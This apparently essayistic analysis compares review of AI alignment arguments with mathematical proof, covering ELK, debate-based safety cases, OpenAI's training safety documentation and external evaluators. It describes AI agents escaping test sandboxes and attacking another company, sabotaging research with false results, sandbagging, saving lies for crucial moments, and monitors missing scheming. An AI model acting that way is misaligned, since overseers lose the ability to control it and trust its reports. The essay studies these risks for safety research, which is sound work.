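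This is encouraging for people who want to extract knowledge from today's models. It doesn't test the breaker's counterexamples, which concern what could happen in some possible system, so any number of such experiments could miss an error in one of them. Later use is a better test when somebody relies on a claim about an existing system. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the sandboxes (isolated environments) in which the company was testing them and attacked another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. Practical use had exposed a weak step in an informal argument, but it also harmed Hugging Face, and a false lemma rarely does that much harm.

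Testing definitions on clear cases carries over best of these standards. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of what a system "knows". They only accept counterexamples in which any reader would agree that the system knew better, because it correctly predicted the effects of an event while denying that the event had happened. They also avoid borderline thefts. In their SmartVault example, a robber who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake has clearly stolen it, but it's less clear whether someone who replaces its atoms one by one over many years has. Mathematicians know that a cube is a polyhedron before they agree on a definition, and they reject any definition that excludes it. Clear cases from the SmartVault can test definitions of "knowledge" in the same way, although there is no proof yet to show which further conditions the definition needs.

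### Arguments that list their own gaps

People who run AI systems have to make decisions before anyone has settled these questions. Some safety-critical industries use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety Cases* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues) argues that such documents can help demonstrate the safety of advanced AI to decision-makers, though it also lists open questions about the method.

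The word "acceptably" changes what counts as an objection. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean only that a system does not pose an unacceptable risk. A breaker refutes a proposal by describing one possible failure, but a critic of a safety case must also argue that the failure is likely or harmful enough to matter.

In 2025, Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute published a sketch of a safety case based on debate. It concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage the work, for instance by reporting false results. The developers train the agent through debates, in which AI systems point out flaws in each other's answers and a human judges who is right.

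Debate can help a judge who can't check the whole answer. Suppose a system gives a false total for a million numbers, and the judge has time to look up only one of them. An opponent asks for the totals of the two halves. If these add up to the original total, at least one of them must be false. The opponent picks a false one and asks for the totals of its halves, and so on. Since 2²⁰ is more than a million, after at most 20 rounds the dispute is about a single number, which the judge looks up.

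In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved a far more general result about debates between perfect players. But the opponent in the example must be able to recognize a false half. In an obfuscated argument, one of many steps is wrong and neither debater can find it, so the honest debater can't show the judge the error.

The sketch has four main claims, and proofs mainly help with one of them.

| Claim | Support it can have | What remains an assumption |
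|---|---|---|
| The agent has become good at debate | measurements during training | the agent isn't deliberately holding back |
| An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest | proofs about idealized debates, and experiments with human judges | honest debaters can find the flaws, and judges seldom make systematic mistakes |
| The agent stays mostly honest in use | continued training and checks | nothing disastrous happens before the training corrects a problem |
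| The setting tolerates some errors | an analysis of how many false results would cause serious harm | the agent can't save its few lies for the moments that matter most |

Buhl and her co-authors present the sketch as a guide to the research that would make it convincing. A critic can also use it to see which of its four claims an objection affects. For example, Christiano and colleagues think that debate would still not solve the SmartVault problem even if researchers overcame every other difficulty with debate, because a system may know things that no debater can put into human terms. Their objection is to the claim about honesty, and it would remain unanswered even if the other three claims were true.

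On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* notes that the guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment of models.

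According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the argument has to cover how training discourages bad behavior, how well the sandboxes contain the model, and how quickly monitors catch problems. Another employee then writes an objection report that looks for flaws in the argument and independently estimates the risk. The training team has to respond to the report. Each senior reviewer, including the chief scientist, can veto the run. If somebody finds a problem that undermines the safety case, such as a new security vulnerability, OpenAI must begin a plan to pause every affected run.

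The objection report makes it someone's job to try to break the argument. Mathematics editors sometimes let an author's colleague referee a paper for correctness, but the objector at OpenAI also has to judge how large a risk is and whether the company should accept it. Loyalty can affect that judgment more easily than it can affect a check for correctness, so it matters more that the objector works for the same company.

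The argument contains no proofs. Teams can test a sandbox by attacking it, or measure how often a monitor catches bad behavior they have planted. OpenAI requires monitors that reliably catch known kinds of bad behavior, so the argument still rests on an assumption about unknown kinds. The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, didn't know whether all this would be enough, but thought a full and genuine version would be a great improvement. By 18 November, OpenAI had reported introducing safety cases.

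Outsiders will examine part of the evidence. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess four claims about whether models might secretly work against their developers:

- Training did not reward such behavior.
- Demanding tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it while employees were using them.
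- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

The claim about employees' use depends heavily on the one about monitors, because a clean record is good evidence only if somebody has shown that the monitor works. A monitor that catches each attempt with a probability of 1 in 10, independently of the others, has a 35 percent chance of missing ten attempts in a row.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind the conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect a reader's ability to assess its findings. Where evidence has been cut, readers will have to trust Apollo, much as they have to trust an author who claims to have picked fifty numbers at random, so the report would not be transferable in Easwaran's sense, however careful the assessors were.

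### Who reviews these arguments now

ARC released the SmartVault report as an online document, and Christiano published his method as a blog post. So neither went to journal referees first, and readers reviewed both in public. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* mentions that ARC also held a contest on the problem, which gave outsiders a reason to take the builder's role.

In the comments on *My research methodology*, an example of this kind of review, people asked what "plausible" meant, found a misleading sentence and a wrong word, and got changes within the discussion. Anyone could read both the questions and Christiano's answers, whereas a referee's questions normally stay private. But commenters choose what to read, and no editor has to make sure that somebody has examined the hardest step.

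Praise in such a discussion may also have little to do with correctness. Ben Pace, who selected the post for wider attention, later gave it a very high score in a review. He valued it for making clear which parts of Christiano's work were technical and which were judgment calls. He wasn't sure he accepted the first step, from human feedback to AI assistants. He had originally written that the post raised his estimate of the chance of solving alignment, but he withdrew that remark. Leading mathematics journals judge importance and correctness separately.

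An objection can take years to have its full effect. Iterated amplification is a proposal in which AI assistants help people evaluate an AI system's work by breaking it into smaller parts. Around 2016, people at a workshop asked how this could work for a translation if the people evaluating it knew only one of the two languages. Shah later asked Christiano why this objection hadn't led him to look for a new method sooner. Christiano said he had hoped the proposal could handle the problem, but by early 2018 he thought it needed fundamentally new ingredients. In hindsight, he felt that some related weaknesses should have been obvious, but there had been too many possible faults to give each one proper attention.

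No study seems to have measured how much reviewers of conceptual alignment arguments agree. A study could follow the approach Inglis and colleagues used for calculus, giving a hundred researchers the same argument and asking which step, if any, fails. Including one failure story that the researchers had never discussed would help, since people who have read the same forum for years may repeat a familiar verdict. Until then, the exchange between Shah and Christiano is a reason to expect less agreement than mathematicians reach about typical proofs.

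### Whether to ask for more mathematics

Wei Dai, another commenter, asked whether Christiano would want proofs of alignment, similar to cryptographers' security proofs, before letting a system become superintelligent. The comparison made Wei Dai more pessimistic, because some systems with security proofs had still turned out to have weaknesses. If careful proofs can fail to protect a well-defined encryption scheme, informal arguments about a system more capable than people look much less reliable.

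Christiano wanted people to prove whatever properties they could and to run extensive experiments, but he did not expect a literal proof of safety. In his experience, theorists can easily describe attacks that a security proof doesn't rule out. He guessed that experts already knew of such weaknesses in the formal model of SSH, a widely used system for secure connections. If so, the proof is correct but the modelling assumption is wrong, so a more rigorous proof about the same model would not help.

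Cryptography's history also suggests that precise definitions can come late. Christiano says early researchers told stories about how somebody might learn something about a secret. These stories only gradually led to definitions such as semantic security, which roughly requires that an encrypted message give an attacker no useful information about its contents. If researchers had insisted on a definition at the start, they might have proved theorems about the wrong one. Turner regrets his power-seeking theorems for roughly this reason.

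But this doesn't justify staying informal permanently. Christiano and colleagues write that robust progress is very difficult without something like proof or experiment, and they expect many questions in alignment theory to turn out subtly mis-posed. They intend their game to supply some of the missing discipline. Christiano thinks that when nobody can find a failure story for a method, researchers can begin to ask why such stories seem impossible, and the answer might become a proof. His later work was more formal. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* describes it as research into "a new proof system" that could explain a model's behavior.

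More mathematics is therefore worth asking for where researchers already agree on definitions. The rules of debate are precise enough to prove theorems about, and a better theorem about obfuscated arguments would strengthen one claim in the sketch. A theorem would support much less the claim that the agent can't save its few lies for the moments that matter most, because nobody has yet defined those moments precisely.
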